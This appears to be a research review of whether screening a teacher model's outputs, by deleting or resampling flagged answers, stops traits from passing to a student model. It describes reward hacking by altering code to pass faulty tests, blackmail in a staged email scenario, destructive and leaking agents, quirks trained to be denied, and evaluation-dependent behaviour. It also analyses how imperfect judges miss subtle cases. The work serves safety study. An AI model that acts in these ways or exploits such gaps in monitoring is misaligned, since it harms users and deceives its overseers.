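The share of examples that would have to change to turn the deletion mixture into the resampling mixture is at most the overall failure rate. If 5% of rollouts fail, the two training mixtures are at least 95% the same. A trait that survives deletion because of what the ordinary responses contain should therefore survive resampling too.

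The remaining few percent could still matter. In Google DeepMind's experiments, answers to about 5% of prompts determined whether the student blackmailed. Resampling gives the student calm answers to frustrating requests. Deletion removes these examples, and a student that never sees such requests may fall back on what it learned in pretraining. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) found that correcting bad medical advice reduced misalignment more than deleting it, but a different model wrote the corrections. Resampled answers would come from the same teacher, and on a hard prompt they may be its least typical ones.

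Dang and colleagues raise another possible advantage of keeping prompts. If the filter leaves only 22 of 60 prompts, which prompts remain may itself give the student information about the teacher, even if every surviving rollout looks clean. Resampling with enough attempts would prevent this. Prompt selection was probably not the main way the trait transferred, because the trait still transferred from their 14- and 32-billion-parameter teachers, which lost little data to the filter.

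### What the passing responses still teach

A training step on one example changes the student's score on a trait test by a small amount. Let $T(\theta)$ be that score for a student with parameters $\theta$. To first order, a step of size $\eta$ on the pair $(x,y)$ changes it by $\eta\,c(x,y)$, where

$$c(x,y)=\nabla_\theta T(\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

A positive $c$ means that learning this response strengthens the trait. Let $c_{\text{pass}}$ and $c_{\text{fail}}$ be the averages over the teacher's passing and failing responses to a prompt. Then

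$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[c]=Z\,c_{\text{pass}}+(1-Z)\,c_{\text{fail}},\qquad \mathbb{E}_{q}[c]=c_{\text{pass}}$$

Resampling removes the failing responses' contribution to the trait but keeps the passing responses' contribution. Suppose each failing response strengthens the trait ten times as much as a passing one, and 5% of responses fail. If a passing response contributes 1, the average contribution per response is $0.95\times1+0.05\times10=1.45$ before resampling and 1 afterwards, so 69% of the original contribution remains. If passing responses contribute nothing, resampling removes the whole effect. The result depends almost entirely on the passing responses' contribution, $c_{\text{pass}}$, which a judge cannot measure by reading the responses.

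*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar first-order expression for training on a judge's scores and warns of a limitation that also applies here: the expression describes only the first step, while a real training run takes many steps with an optimizer that rescales the gradient.

SFT also has no direct way to penalise the responses that failed. As Kruszewski and colleagues note, fine-tuning on accepted samples minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$, a loss that grows whenever the student gives too little probability to something in the data. The student must therefore learn to produce every kind of passing response, including the faintly despairing ones. Despairing responses that the judge rejected become less likely only because probabilities must sum to one, and they never become impossible. In an example from Kim and colleagues, deleting every text that contains the word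 "bad" and fine-tuning on the rest makes the model write "bad" less often, but it can still write it.

If teacher and student share their initial weights, screening can do somewhat better than the theorem of Cloud and colleagues suggests, because the theorem covers a student that imitates the teacher's unscreened output. A judge that removes the responses most typical of the trait adds a push in the opposite direction, which grows with how much more often the teacher fails the judge than the untrained student would. For lists of numbers, the judge finds nothing to reject, so there is no push and the theorem's conclusion stands.

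### When the judge makes mistakes

So far the judge has defined what counts as the trait. Now suppose a share $b$ of the teacher's rollouts really are bad. The judge misses a share $m$ of the bad ones and wrongly rejects a share $f$ of the good ones. A rollout is both bad and accepted with probability $bm$, and both good and accepted with probability $(1-b)(1-f)$. The share of bad responses in the resampled data is therefore

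$$\frac{bm}{bm+(1-b)(1-f)}$$

With $b=0.3$, $m=0.1$ and $f=0.05$, this is $0.03/(0.03+0.665)$, or about 4%. Resampling has cut the bad share from 30% to 4%, and further attempts cannot cut it any more. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula for a capped search. If $a$ is the chance that a rollout is both good and accepted, and $s$ the chance that it is accepted, then $N$ attempts yield a good accepted response with probability

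$$S_N=\frac{a}{s}\bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr)$$

More attempts raise only the second factor, the chance of finding an output the judge accepts, so the product can't exceed the first factor, the judge's precision. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) likewise concludes that training datasets built by rejection sampling with an imperfect checker may contain mislabelled examples.

The bad responses that remain after resampling are mostly subtle, because judges miss subtle cases more often. Suppose half of the bad responses are blatant and the judge misses 1% of those, while it misses 19% of the subtle half. The overall miss rate is still 10%, but 19 of every 20 bad responses that remain are subtle. Conmy's data are consistent with this. Rejecting every rollout flagged by at least one of three judging passes removed 1,988 of 20,000 rollouts instead of 1,011. Of the additional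 rollouts removed, 93% never scored above 2 out of 10 for negative emotion.

An imperfect judge can also make resampling worse than deletion. Suppose the error rates are the same, but 90% of responses are bad on a difficult tenth of the prompts and none are bad on the rest. Nearly half of the accepted responses to the difficult prompts are then bad, because good ones are scarce. Deletion drops most of these prompts, so only 1.0% of responses in the whole dataset are bad. Resampling continues until every difficult prompt has an accepted response, which raises the share to 4.9%.

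Real judges may err more than these examples assume. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checkers, cites a language-model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. With those error rates and $b=0.3$, about 15% of the resampled data would be bad. Judging correctness in mathematics differs from spotting despair, so this example only indicates how large such errors can be.

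Adding judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote lowers the ceiling if it multiplies wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. This happened on the mathematics benchmark but not on a set of science questions.

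The judge must also read everything the student will train on. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) describes a math checker that accepted a rollout containing a correct calculation of how much of a wall someone could paint in nine minutes, followed by an unrelated discussion of spelling. The checker tested only the answer, but SFT trains on the whole text. Similarly, a judge that screens for distress but reads only the final answer would miss any distress in the reasoning.

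### Properties that selection does change

Choosing among a teacher's responses works well for properties that a program can score directly. Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, called this active inheritance. They drew several responses to each prompt, fine-tuned a student on the one that scored best on a chosen property, and compared it with a student trained on responses picked at random from the same pool. In the results below, a single teacher, LLaMa2-7B, supplied all ten candidates for each prompt. Lower toxicity is better, and the diversity score measures how varied the vocabulary is.

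| Student | Property | Before training | Random choice | Best-scoring choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa2-7B | Toxicity | 71.7 | 68.1 | 50.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Toxicity | 65.2 | 70.3 | 43.2 |
| LLaMa2-7B | Lexical diversity | 56.4 | 63.1 | 72.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Lexical diversity | 55.5 | 67.7 | 79.4 |
| LLaMa2-7B | Length in tokens | 196 | 184 | 211 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Length in tokens | 148 | 290 | 313 |

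The toxicity result is the best evidence that choosing among one teacher's own responses can reduce an unwanted behaviour in a student. Compared with random choice, selection lowered the toxicity score by 17 points in one student and 27 in the other. The length result for Mixtral is less encouraging, because most of the change came from the teacher's ordinary behaviour. Training on randomly chosen LLaMa2 responses lengthened Mixtral's answers by 142 tokens, and selection added only 23 more.

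The conditions were also easier than in trait transfer. Shimabucoro and colleagues selected for the same property they later tested, and their toxicity prompts came from a collection made to draw out toxic text. They also kept the best of several responses, which is a stronger intervention than accepting the first that passes because it favours the mildest answer even when all the candidates would have passed.

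The usual formula for the divergence caused by keeping the best of $n$ responses is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which gives 1.4 nats for ten. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) treats it as an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.7 nats, however large $n$ becomes. A pass-or-fail judge also limits the divergence, because it rates all the responses it accepts equally. If 95% of responses pass, the data stays about 0.05 nats from the teacher's distribution whether the developer draws ten responses or a hundred. A developer would therefore change the data more by using a graded score and keeping the lowest-scoring response.

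Selecting strongly for one score can change other properties too. Shimabucoro and colleagues warn that they did not monitor such side effects, and in one of their examples the less toxic student refuses to answer. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* tried choosing the response with the highest likelihood under the teacher. This often picked cleaner solutions but sometimes favoured repetitive text.

Resampling can also succeed on the measured property and fail on a hidden one. When Kim and Choi used resampling to match the first digits of their raven-loving and snail-loving teachers, the preference still transferred. They measured how strongly each token indicated which teacher had written it. This signal kept 98% of its original strength after resampling, but only 53% under the ban on fourteen features, which did reduce transfer. Resampling had changed which lists the students saw, but the teachers'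 token choices within those lists remained almost as distinguishable as before.

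## Experiments in which traits passed through screened responses

A clean test of resampling would take one teacher with an unwanted trait, build one dataset by deleting its bad answers and another by resampling them, and train a student on each. Nobody appears to have published that comparison by early December 2026, five months after *Open distillation of hereditary traits* listed resampling as an open question. The closest is an experiment from August 2025 that trained a model on resampled answers. Another small experiment resampled answers but trained no student. Most of the remaining evidence comes from studies that deleted or edited a teacher's bad output, and it applies to resampling only to the extent that the surviving answers would be the same.

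### Resampled code without reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task's tests without doing the task. In the LessWrong post *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) tried to produce it from data that contained no examples of it. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each had one wrong test case, so a program could pass every test only by making an exception for that case. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that meant making the exception, and it did so in 28% of its responses.

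For each problem, the researchers drew ten responses, discarded the hacks and picked one of the others at random. If all ten were hacks, they dropped the problem. This is equivalent to resampling until a response passes, up to ten times, and deleting the problem if none does, because a random passing response has the same distribution as the first one to pass. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the 146 responses they had kept, without the system prompt that encouraged hacks.

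The model fine-tuned without the system prompt hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. Training on the same responses with the system prompt left in reduced hacking.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the code. Half of the accepted responses mentioned the test cases in their reasoning, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. In one response, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers, and a faulty test expected 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to satisfy the test, then wrote a correct function. Such reasoning is likely after a system prompt about passing tests, so training on it with that prompt teaches the model little. Without the prompt, the model gave the reasoning a low probability, so training pushed the model toward thinking about the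 tests unprompted.

Several other explanations for the rise in hacking fail. The judge missed two or three hacks, but the researchers found these while reading many of the responses by hand and removed them. The effect also appeared in a multiple-choice version, where the model chose between an honest program and a hacked one, so no judge was needed. General damage from fine-tuning can't explain the rise, because the same responses lowered hacking when the original prompt stayed in place.

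A changed mix of problems is also unlikely to be the main cause. One reader suggested that filtering removes the problems where hacking comes naturally and leaves odd cases in which the model talks about hacking without doing it. The reader gave an 80% chance that keeping one honest response per problem would at least halve the effect on other models, but the researchers had already built the dataset that way. A problem is dropped only if all ten sampled responses hack, which happens about once in a thousand times if the model hacks that problem half the time. Even at a 90% hacking rate, about two thirds of such problems stay in the data.

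The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's responses. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before training. But in every model, removing the system prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* concludes that the effect is not purely subliminal, which fits the data, since the responses contain readable discussion of tests.

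Resampling failed in this experiment, but the judge checked only the finished program. A judge that also rejected reasoning about the tests might have done better. The lead author guessed that halving the share of responses that mention tests in this way would cut the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. The post doesn't report an experiment that tried this, or a training run on the code alone.

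The trait also came from a system prompt, whereas developers mostly worry about traits trained into a teacher's weights. The two cases may work similarly, because in both, a student without the trait would give a low probability to whatever the trait adds to the teacher's text. Tang and Yen did train on answers from teachers with trained-in dispositions, but they kept each teacher's first correct answer and did not select for the absence of the trait.

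### Redrawing until the model stops mentioning a test

A separate experiment on what resampling leaves in the data used a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model that Tim Hua and colleagues had trained on documents about Python style. According to the documents, people who evaluate AI models like code with type hints (notes stating what kind of data a function accepts), while ordinary users prefer simpler code. The model used type hints in about 70% of its answers when the prompt told it that it was being evaluated, and in 12% when the prompt described ordinary use. Nearly all the additional type hints were in responses that explicitly mentioned the evaluation.

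The experimenter redrew each response that mentioned the evaluation until a monitoring model found no mention, up to 20 attempts. If mentions of the evaluation and type hints had depended on each other, type hints should have dropped to their background rate of about 10%. They still appeared in about half of the redrawn responses. This implies a rate of roughly 40% over all responses, higher than the 25% the model showed when told to answer without reasoning. Redrawing only from the paragraph before the first mention did slightly worse than redrawing the whole response, though the uncertainty was large.

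The prompt still told the model that it was being evaluated, and the monitor blocked only one sign that the model had noticed this. The experimenter roughly estimated that, of the 40 percentage points, about 10 were background, 15 came from a tendency that needs no reasoning, and 15 came from reasoning that led to type hints without mentioning an evaluation, such as appeals to professional coding standards.

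This experiment did not include a student, so it did not directly test trait transfer. A student would probably copy the type hints, which are visible in the code, but it might not learn to behave differently when someone is testing it. The result also comes from one model and depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Because the experimenter redrew only responses that had mentioned the evaluation, the coding problems that produced them may have been more likely than average to elicit type hints.

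### Deleting or cutting out the bad behaviour

When Google DeepMind deleted prompts from Gemini's training data, it was studying traits that no one had intended. Other researchers have deliberately planted a trait in the teacher, which lets them compare that teacher with a similar one that lacks the trait.

Dang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer destructive actions, such as deleting an account instead of suspending it. They had this teacher write 400 short plans for harmless tasks, such as reading files or producing reports. A filter deleted every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 word patterns, including "wipe", "clean" and "discard". In three runs, the filter removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the plans.

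Three students, each a fresh copy of the original model trained on the remaining plans, attempted 100 tasks where both destructive and harmless actions were reasonable. They chose a destructive action first in 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8% of trials, an average of 35.5%, compared with 1.2% before training. In a simulated environment where the actions took effect, 33.9% of the students' attempts irreversibly destroyed something, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

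Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, edited the data instead. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 records of an agent using tools. Some records included harmful steps, such as shutting down another agent's process. Gemini then cut out the harmful steps and left the rest in place. One record went from eight tool calls to five, losing a command that slowed another program and two checks that had led up to it. This method differs from deleting whole rollouts because it keeps most of the original text, and from resampling because it doesn't draw a new response.

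Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the records and placed it in a staged scenario where it could leak confidential information. The model leaked the information in 24.9% of trials after fine-tuning on the original records, in 24.6% after fine-tuning on the edited ones, and in 4.6% without fine-tuning.

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) of Redwood Research studied traits that were better hidden. Their teachers were 14 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had given a secret quirk, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had trained to deny it. The students were ordinary copies of Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned on the teachers' answers to general chat requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged every answer that showed the quirk. The share flagged ranged from about 0.01% for one quirk to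 over 80% for flattery.

Deleting the flagged answers did not significantly change how often the students reported having the quirk when asked about themselves. This measure is indirect because a student can describe a quirk without acting on it. In the main experiments, which trained students on the teachers' token probabilities as well as their text, 65% of students' answers to the most direct questioning reported the quirk, compared with 22% of teachers' answers. The deletion test used plain supervised fine-tuning, which produced lower rates of self-report.

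### Could the judge have missed something?

Wang (2026) used a mathematics task in which a model can either solve the problem or tamper with the test. Fine-tuning taught models to cheat even when only a small fraction of the examples showed cheating, so a few responses missed by the screen can matter.

Dang and colleagues told a second language model to reject any plan that even hinted at removing something. It rejected one more plan. Students trained without that plan chose destructive actions 41.8% of the time on average, slightly more often than before. The researchers had tested this second model on only eight examples, though it classified all of them correctly. Removing the one plan also raised one student's rate from 8.8% to 27.8%, so small differences between students in this experiment mean little.

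Examples missed by screening are unlikely to explain how one quirk passed to students in the study by Prasanna and colleagues. The teacher becomes more cheerful as a conversation goes on. It cannot show this in a single answer, and the training data contained only single answers. Under direct questioning, students still described the quirk in over 80% of their answers, compared with 22.5% for the teacher. Six training answers attributed the behaviour to other characters, but removing these and other flagged answers did not lower the students' rate.

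The case is weaker for Dixit's experiment, because Dixit doesn't report an independent check for harmful steps that Gemini had missed, only that the tool names left in the records gave no sign of bad intent. Removing the steps Gemini caught changed the leaking rate by only 0.3 percentage points, so any that remained would have had to do as much harm as the full set, which is possible given Wang's result.

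### Style, missing prompts and general damage

A student might also act badly because it has copied the form of the teacher's answers. The destructive teacher wrote plans of about 9 to 14 words, while the original model wrote about 65, and a simple classifier based on word counts told the two apart perfectly. Dang and colleagues therefore trained a comparison teacher on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but replaced every destructive tool with a reversible one. This teacher's plans were just as short. They trained another comparison teacher on random harmless tasks.

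In the one-step test, students of these two teachers chose a destructive action in 6.9% and 16.4% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. A model that learns to write short plans also learns to commit to an action immediately, and that action is sometimes destructive. When the models could look up information before acting, the increase nearly disappeared for both comparison students but remained for students of the destructive teacher.

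| Experiment | Measure | Student of the bad teacher, screened data | Student of the comparison teacher | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues, one-step plans | Destructive action first | 35.5% | 6.9% | 1.2% |
| Dang and colleagues, actions carried out | Destructive action first | 24.9% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Dixit, harmful steps cut out | Leaks information | 24.6% | 15.5% | 4.6% |

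Style therefore doesn't explain about 20 percentage points of the effect in the second row. The visible choice of tools doesn't explain them either, because the destructive teacher's remaining plans used milder tools than the comparison teacher's. A student that only copied those plans would have become more cautious.

The filter also changed which prompts the students saw, and the run that lost the most data produced the most destructive student. In eight of the ten conditions that Dang and colleagues examined, transfer was stronger when the filter removed more data, although this pattern could be due to chance. It could also reflect the teacher's bias, since a strongly biased teacher would lose more plans to the filter and have more bias to pass on.

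The filter removed little of the larger models' data, but their students still became more destructive. The 14-billion-parameter student chose a destructive action in 33.1% of trials, up from 3.8% before training, and the 32-billion-parameter student did so in 22.8%, up from 6.6%. Because the filter rejected so few plans, resampling them would have produced nearly the same data as deleting them, so it would probably have failed here too.

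The quirk experiment supports the same conclusion. Students confessed about equally often whether or not the researchers had deleted the flagged answers, so the loss of prompts can't have caused the confessions. A resampled dataset would have the prompts of the full dataset and the kind of answers found in the filtered one, so it would be surprising if resampling removed a trait that survived in both.

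Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, whatever the data contains, but Dang and colleagues found little general damage. Their student scored close to the original model on tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic, and it almost always obeyed when a prompt prohibited destruction. Prasanna and colleagues trained a student on answers from a teacher without a quirk and scored it for all 14 quirks. For 12 of them, the student appeared to confess in at most 1.5% of answers. The rate reached 16.5% for emotional bonding with users and for self-promotion, mainly because a model pressed to name a hidden goal tends to invent one of those kinds. For students of the teachers with those two quirks, the rates were 100% and 97%, respectively.

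General damage accounts for much more of Dixit's result. Leaking rose to 7.3% after training on a public dataset of tool use, to 11.0% after training on records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written as harmless from the start, and to 15.5% after training on similar records from Gemini. The edited records raised leaking by 20 points and Gemini's harmless records raised it by about 11, which leaves about 9 to attribute to the harmful originals. Those 9 points may have another cause, because cutting steps out of a record leaves gaps, and Dixit did not test harmless records with steps removed at random. All the leaking rates come from a single scenario prompt.

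Gemini wrote both the harmless records and the edited ones, but the harmless records still led to much less leaking. In the coding experiment, too, the teacher wrote its responses under an instruction that encouraged the bad behaviour. If a trait comes from the teacher's instructions, changing them may help a developer more than screening the teacher's responses.

### More accepted answers, more transfer

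Resampling keeps the dataset at its full size, which is usually an advantage but may also strengthen a hidden trait. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, a teacher whose system prompt told it to be evil wrote lists of numbers, and a filter kept only correctly formatted lists that showed no sign of the trait. Students trained on these lists then answered 300 open questions. Three language models judged 10.7% of the answers unsafe when the student had trained on 10,000 lists, 23.0% when it had trained on 20,000 and 33.7% when it had trained on 40,000. They judged 2.0% unsafe for a comparison student whose teacher didn't have the evil prompt. Human judges rated 38.0% of answers unsafe for the largest dataset and 3.3% for the comparison student.

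The kind of answer also changed. When asked how to make a quick buck, the comparison student suggested selling unused items online, while the student trained on 40,000 lists suggested online scams. How often the latter opened its replies to harmful requests with a refusal barely changed, so the training had not simply broken its safety behaviour.

More data also strengthened transfer between model families, where the signal is usually weak. The researchers told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT and removed all model names from its output. After training on 100,000 examples, a Gemma student ranked GPT as its most likely identity.

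Prasanna and colleagues found that the number of different examples matters more than the amount of training. They told a Qwen teacher to love an animal, deleted answers that referred to it, and trained a Llama student on the rest. The student named the animal 34% of the time after training once on each of 16,000 different answers, but only 2% of the time after training 16 times on each of 1,000 answers. Its mathematics scores stayed about the same with the smaller set.

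Deleting answers and repeating the rest might therefore block some traits better than resampling would. When 5% of responses fail, the two methods give the student nearly the same number of different answers, but when 84% fail, resampling gives about six times as many. The number of answers doesn't determine transfer on its own, though, since Dang and colleagues saw the strongest transfer in the run that kept only 64 plans.

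Transfer also depends on which of the passing answers the student sees. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) scored examples by how strongly the current student's probabilities linked them to the teacher's preference. With the amount of data held equal, replacing training examples with high-scoring ones led to more transfer than replacing them at random in all six combinations of model and trait. A developer could use a similar score when resampling and choose the lowest-scoring answers, although finding that high-scoring examples increase transfer doesn't show that low-scoring ones would reduce it.

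### Traits that stayed behind, and a filter that helped

Some traits do not pass easily through text. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to be destructive mainly when a prompt contained a certain phrase, and its students did not pick up the rule. That teacher had learned from fewer destructive examples, so its bias may have been too weak. But *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reported a similar result for teachers that refused almost every request containing a trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, while students trained on the teachers' token probabilities could inherit much more. If students did not inherit such a trait after screening, that would be weak evidence that the screening worked, because the trait might not have transferred anyway.

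Deletion can also work if it targets the right examples. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used a language model to predict which kinds of misbehaviour a dataset would cause, then deleted the examples that seemed responsible. On ordinary chat data, this often reduced misalignment on a multiple-choice test. The benefit grew when the researchers mixed in 10% sycophantic examples, which flatter the user or agree too readily, whereas deleting examples at random did not help. In open-ended conversations, the improvement appeared only in the longest tests, which ran for 30 turns.

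The chat data had passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data, so ordinary moderation had missed the examples that mattered. The same kind of prediction could be used in resampling to reject answers based on what they are likely to teach, even when nothing in them looks wrong.

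## Deleting prompts compared with replacing their answers

Deleting prompts can fail even when the developer deletes the ones that matter. In Google DeepMind's role-play experiment, replacing the answers removed blackmail, but deleting the prompts did not. The experiment was part of a June 2026 study that found the same pattern for a second trait. In July, Arthur Conmy got much the same result for blackmail with openly available models.

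### Changing the answers and keeping the prompts

Google DeepMind investigated which part of Gemini's training caused three traits. The first was distress under repeated criticism. The second was date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is 2026. To measure date confusion, the team used 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026 and counted how often an automatic rater flagged such doubt in the reasoning or the answer. The third was blackmail in a staged scenario where an AI agent reading a company's email learns of an affair and can use it as leverage.

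The method starts from two SFT pipelines that differ in their pretrained model, their prompts and their answers. Gemini 3 Flash shows all three traits after its own SFT, and Olmo 3 shows none after its SFT. The team then moved from one pipeline towards the other in steps:

1. Train the pretrained Gemini model on Olmo's prompts and Olmo's answers. If a trait remains, it comes from pretraining, or the prompts leave a gap that the student fills from pretraining.
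2. Keep Olmo's prompts but have a Gemini model answer them. If a trait appears here and not in step 1, the answers caused it.
3. Mix the two sets of answers, prompt by prompt, to find out which answers matter.

The team compares replacing answers to activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a model's internal state from one run into another instead of setting it to zero. Both methods substitute something for what they remove. The student is still trained on the same prompts and the same number of examples, so a change in its behaviour can't come from missing prompts.

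The team drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and assembled four sets of answers to them. One set was the Olmo project's own answers, which came from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other sets, with one answer per prompt. The team trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash separately on each set.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted in the student trained on Gemini's answers but not in the students trained on the other three sets of answers. Students of the three newly sampled teachers roughly followed their teachers' scores, but showed less date confusion and more blackmail. The team takes this mismatch as a sign that students don't simply copy every trait of the teacher.

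A student might also not blackmail anyone because it fails to identify the opportunity. The student trained on Olmo's answers identified the opportunity in its reasoning slightly less often than the other students did. But when only responses that identified the opportunity are counted, it still had the lowest blackmail rate, so lower awareness can't explain the whole difference.

Gemini's distress, by contrast, fell when the team moved from Gemini's own prompts to Olmo's, and none of the four sets of answers to Olmo's prompts made much difference after that. Replacing answers therefore does not work for every trait. Gemini's SFT prompts may include frustrating requests on which its teacher shows distress, or they may leave the student's behaviour under pressure unspecified, but the team did not determine which. Pretraining also seems to contribute, because the pretrained Gemini model showed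 more distress than the pretrained Olmo model after training on the same Olmo data.

### Keep, drop, swap in, swap out

The team first mixed the Gemini and Olmo answers at random. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of answers from Gemini. Blackmail was noisier and seemed to require a smaller share of Gemini answers.

Feng and colleagues did a similar experiment with phantom transfer, in which a teacher's preference survives in its screened answers to ordinary instructions. They kept the prompts fixed and replaced some of the biased teacher's answers with clean ones. The student's preference for Ronald Reagan weakened as the share of clean answers grew, and when few enough biased answers remained, it was no stronger than before training. Random replacement can therefore remove a trait, but it may require replacing a large share of the dataset.

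Google DeepMind then tried replacing selected answers. An automatic rater flagged the prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date (734 of the 10,000) and those where either answer involved role-play (540). The team used the date prompts to study date confusion and the role-play prompts to study blackmail. For each behavior, it trained students on four versions of the data.

| Version | Selected prompts | All other prompts | Result |
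|---|---|---|---|
| Swap in | Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | The behaviour appears |
| Drop, Olmo elsewhere | deleted | Olmo's answers | Almost no change from all-Olmo data |
| Swap out | Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | The behaviour disappears |
| Drop, Gemini elsewhere | deleted | Gemini's answers | Almost no change from all-Gemini data |

The last two rows are the most relevant comparison for a developer. Both students learned from Gemini's answers to more than 90% of the original prompts, and neither saw Gemini's answers to the selected prompts. The only difference was that one student saw another source's answers to the selected prompts, and only that student lost the behaviour.

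When the role-play prompts are deleted, the student's blackmail must come largely from Gemini's answers to the other prompts, which the team describes as adjacent behaviour leaking in. If the student were instead falling back on its pretraining, and pretraining favoured blackmail, then blackmail should also have appeared in the second row, where the other answers came from Olmo, but it didn't.

The team also tried three other sets of prompts: 210 that either model refused, the 89 of those that came from the safety dataset WildGuardMix, and 2,327 on which either model mentioned that it might be in a simulation. None affected date confusion more than the team expected, but almost all affected blackmail. Training a student on Gemini's answers to the 89 WildGuardMix prompts, less than 1% of the data, and Olmo's answers to the rest was enough to increase blackmail.

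That result complicates the team's interpretation that Gemini blackmails because it likes to role-play. Gemini's role-play answers can produce the behaviour, but so can some of its refusals or the answers it gives when the other model refuses. The sets may also overlap, since a harmful request can be part of a fictional scene.

The team calls its results preliminary. All the swaps used Olmo's prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether replacing 5% of the answers in Gemini's real SFT data would have the same effect.

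### What the swaps rule out

For date confusion and blackmail, the results fairly directly rule out two of the team's explanations. Pretraining alone can't explain these behaviours, because the same pretrained model lost both when it trained on Olmo's answers. The choice of prompts alone can't explain them either, because the same prompts led to different behaviour when paired with different answers. Both explanations remain possible for distress.

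The differences between the three traits were already evidence against the idea of a single ready-made Gemini character. The team finds mild support for the idea that the student infers a character from the SFT answers, because each behaviour increased gradually with more Gemini answers. It does not know whether this inference or simple generalisation from mild examples caused the leak after deletion.

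The inferred-character explanation fits the results of the targeted swaps less well than those of the random swaps. After the role-play swap, the blackmail disappeared even though Gemini had still written about 95% of the answers, which is plenty of evidence about the author's character. The explanation could still be right if students learn how an assistant behaves in each kind of situation separately, using fiction answers as evidence about fiction and arithmetic answers as evidence about arithmetic. But that would be hard to distinguish from learning a related habit.

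### Different starting weights and a common parent

Google DeepMind's argument against subliminal learning depends on the teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gemini 3 Flash having different starting weights, but the two models are closely related. Both are based on Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). The cards don't specify whether "based on" refers to weights, architecture, training data or training on Gemini 3 Pro's outputs. The team's statement that the starting weights differ can be correct under most of these readings.

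*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original experiments on subliminal learning as showing that, for the student to inherit the teacher's traits, the two had to share a base model or have bases that behave alike. Two models with the same parent might meet the second condition to some degree.

Transfer was weaker when the teacher and student came from different developers. Feng and colleagues had a cat-loving Qwen model write a million number lists, then trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on them. The Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in only a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* also found substantially weaker transfer between different models.

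Traits pass between models more easily through ordinary language than through numbers. Vo and colleagues cite a study by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which natural-language data passed a trait to a model with a different architecture. So if the teacher and student have different weights, a hidden signal in the teacher's token choices is less likely, but the student could still inherit a trait in some other way that a judge would miss.

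The role-play swap is better evidence against subliminal learning than the weights are. It replaced 540 of 10,000 answers and removed the blackmail behaviour. If a faint signal in all of Gemini's answers had caused the blackmail, the swap should have removed only roughly 5% of that signal and left most of the behaviour. This argument holds however closely the two models are related, but it can't rule out a token signal that happens to be concentrated in role-play answers.

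### Distress in a Qwen student

Conmy's replication went further by using teachers and students from different developers. Each main experiment used 20,000 prompts that followed the mix in Olmo 3's SFT data, and trained the student with LoRA for one pass over the teacher's answers. The replication isn't a fully independent check on Google DeepMind, because in June 2026 Conmy listed a job there working on Gemini's post-training, though Conmy did the work outside any employer. In *Hereditary Weights*, Conmy also released 77 sets of trained weights from the experiments, which other researchers can test.

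For distress, the teacher was Gemma 3 27B, a Google model known for expressing despair when criticized, and the student was the pretrained Qwen3.5-9B. During testing, a judge scored the most negative passage in each reply from 0 to 10, and Conmy averaged the scores. The filter removed every training rollout with a score of 1 or more, and the student still averaged 0.68. A stricter filter, which removed every rollout flagged by any of three judging passes, discarded about twice as many and lowered the average only to 0.63. The ranges across training runs overlapped, so the difference may be noise.

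These averages are low, and the student was less distressed than its teacher. Most replies that showed distress scored between 1 and 4. But a few were striking, such as a filtered student's "My mind is going around the drain."

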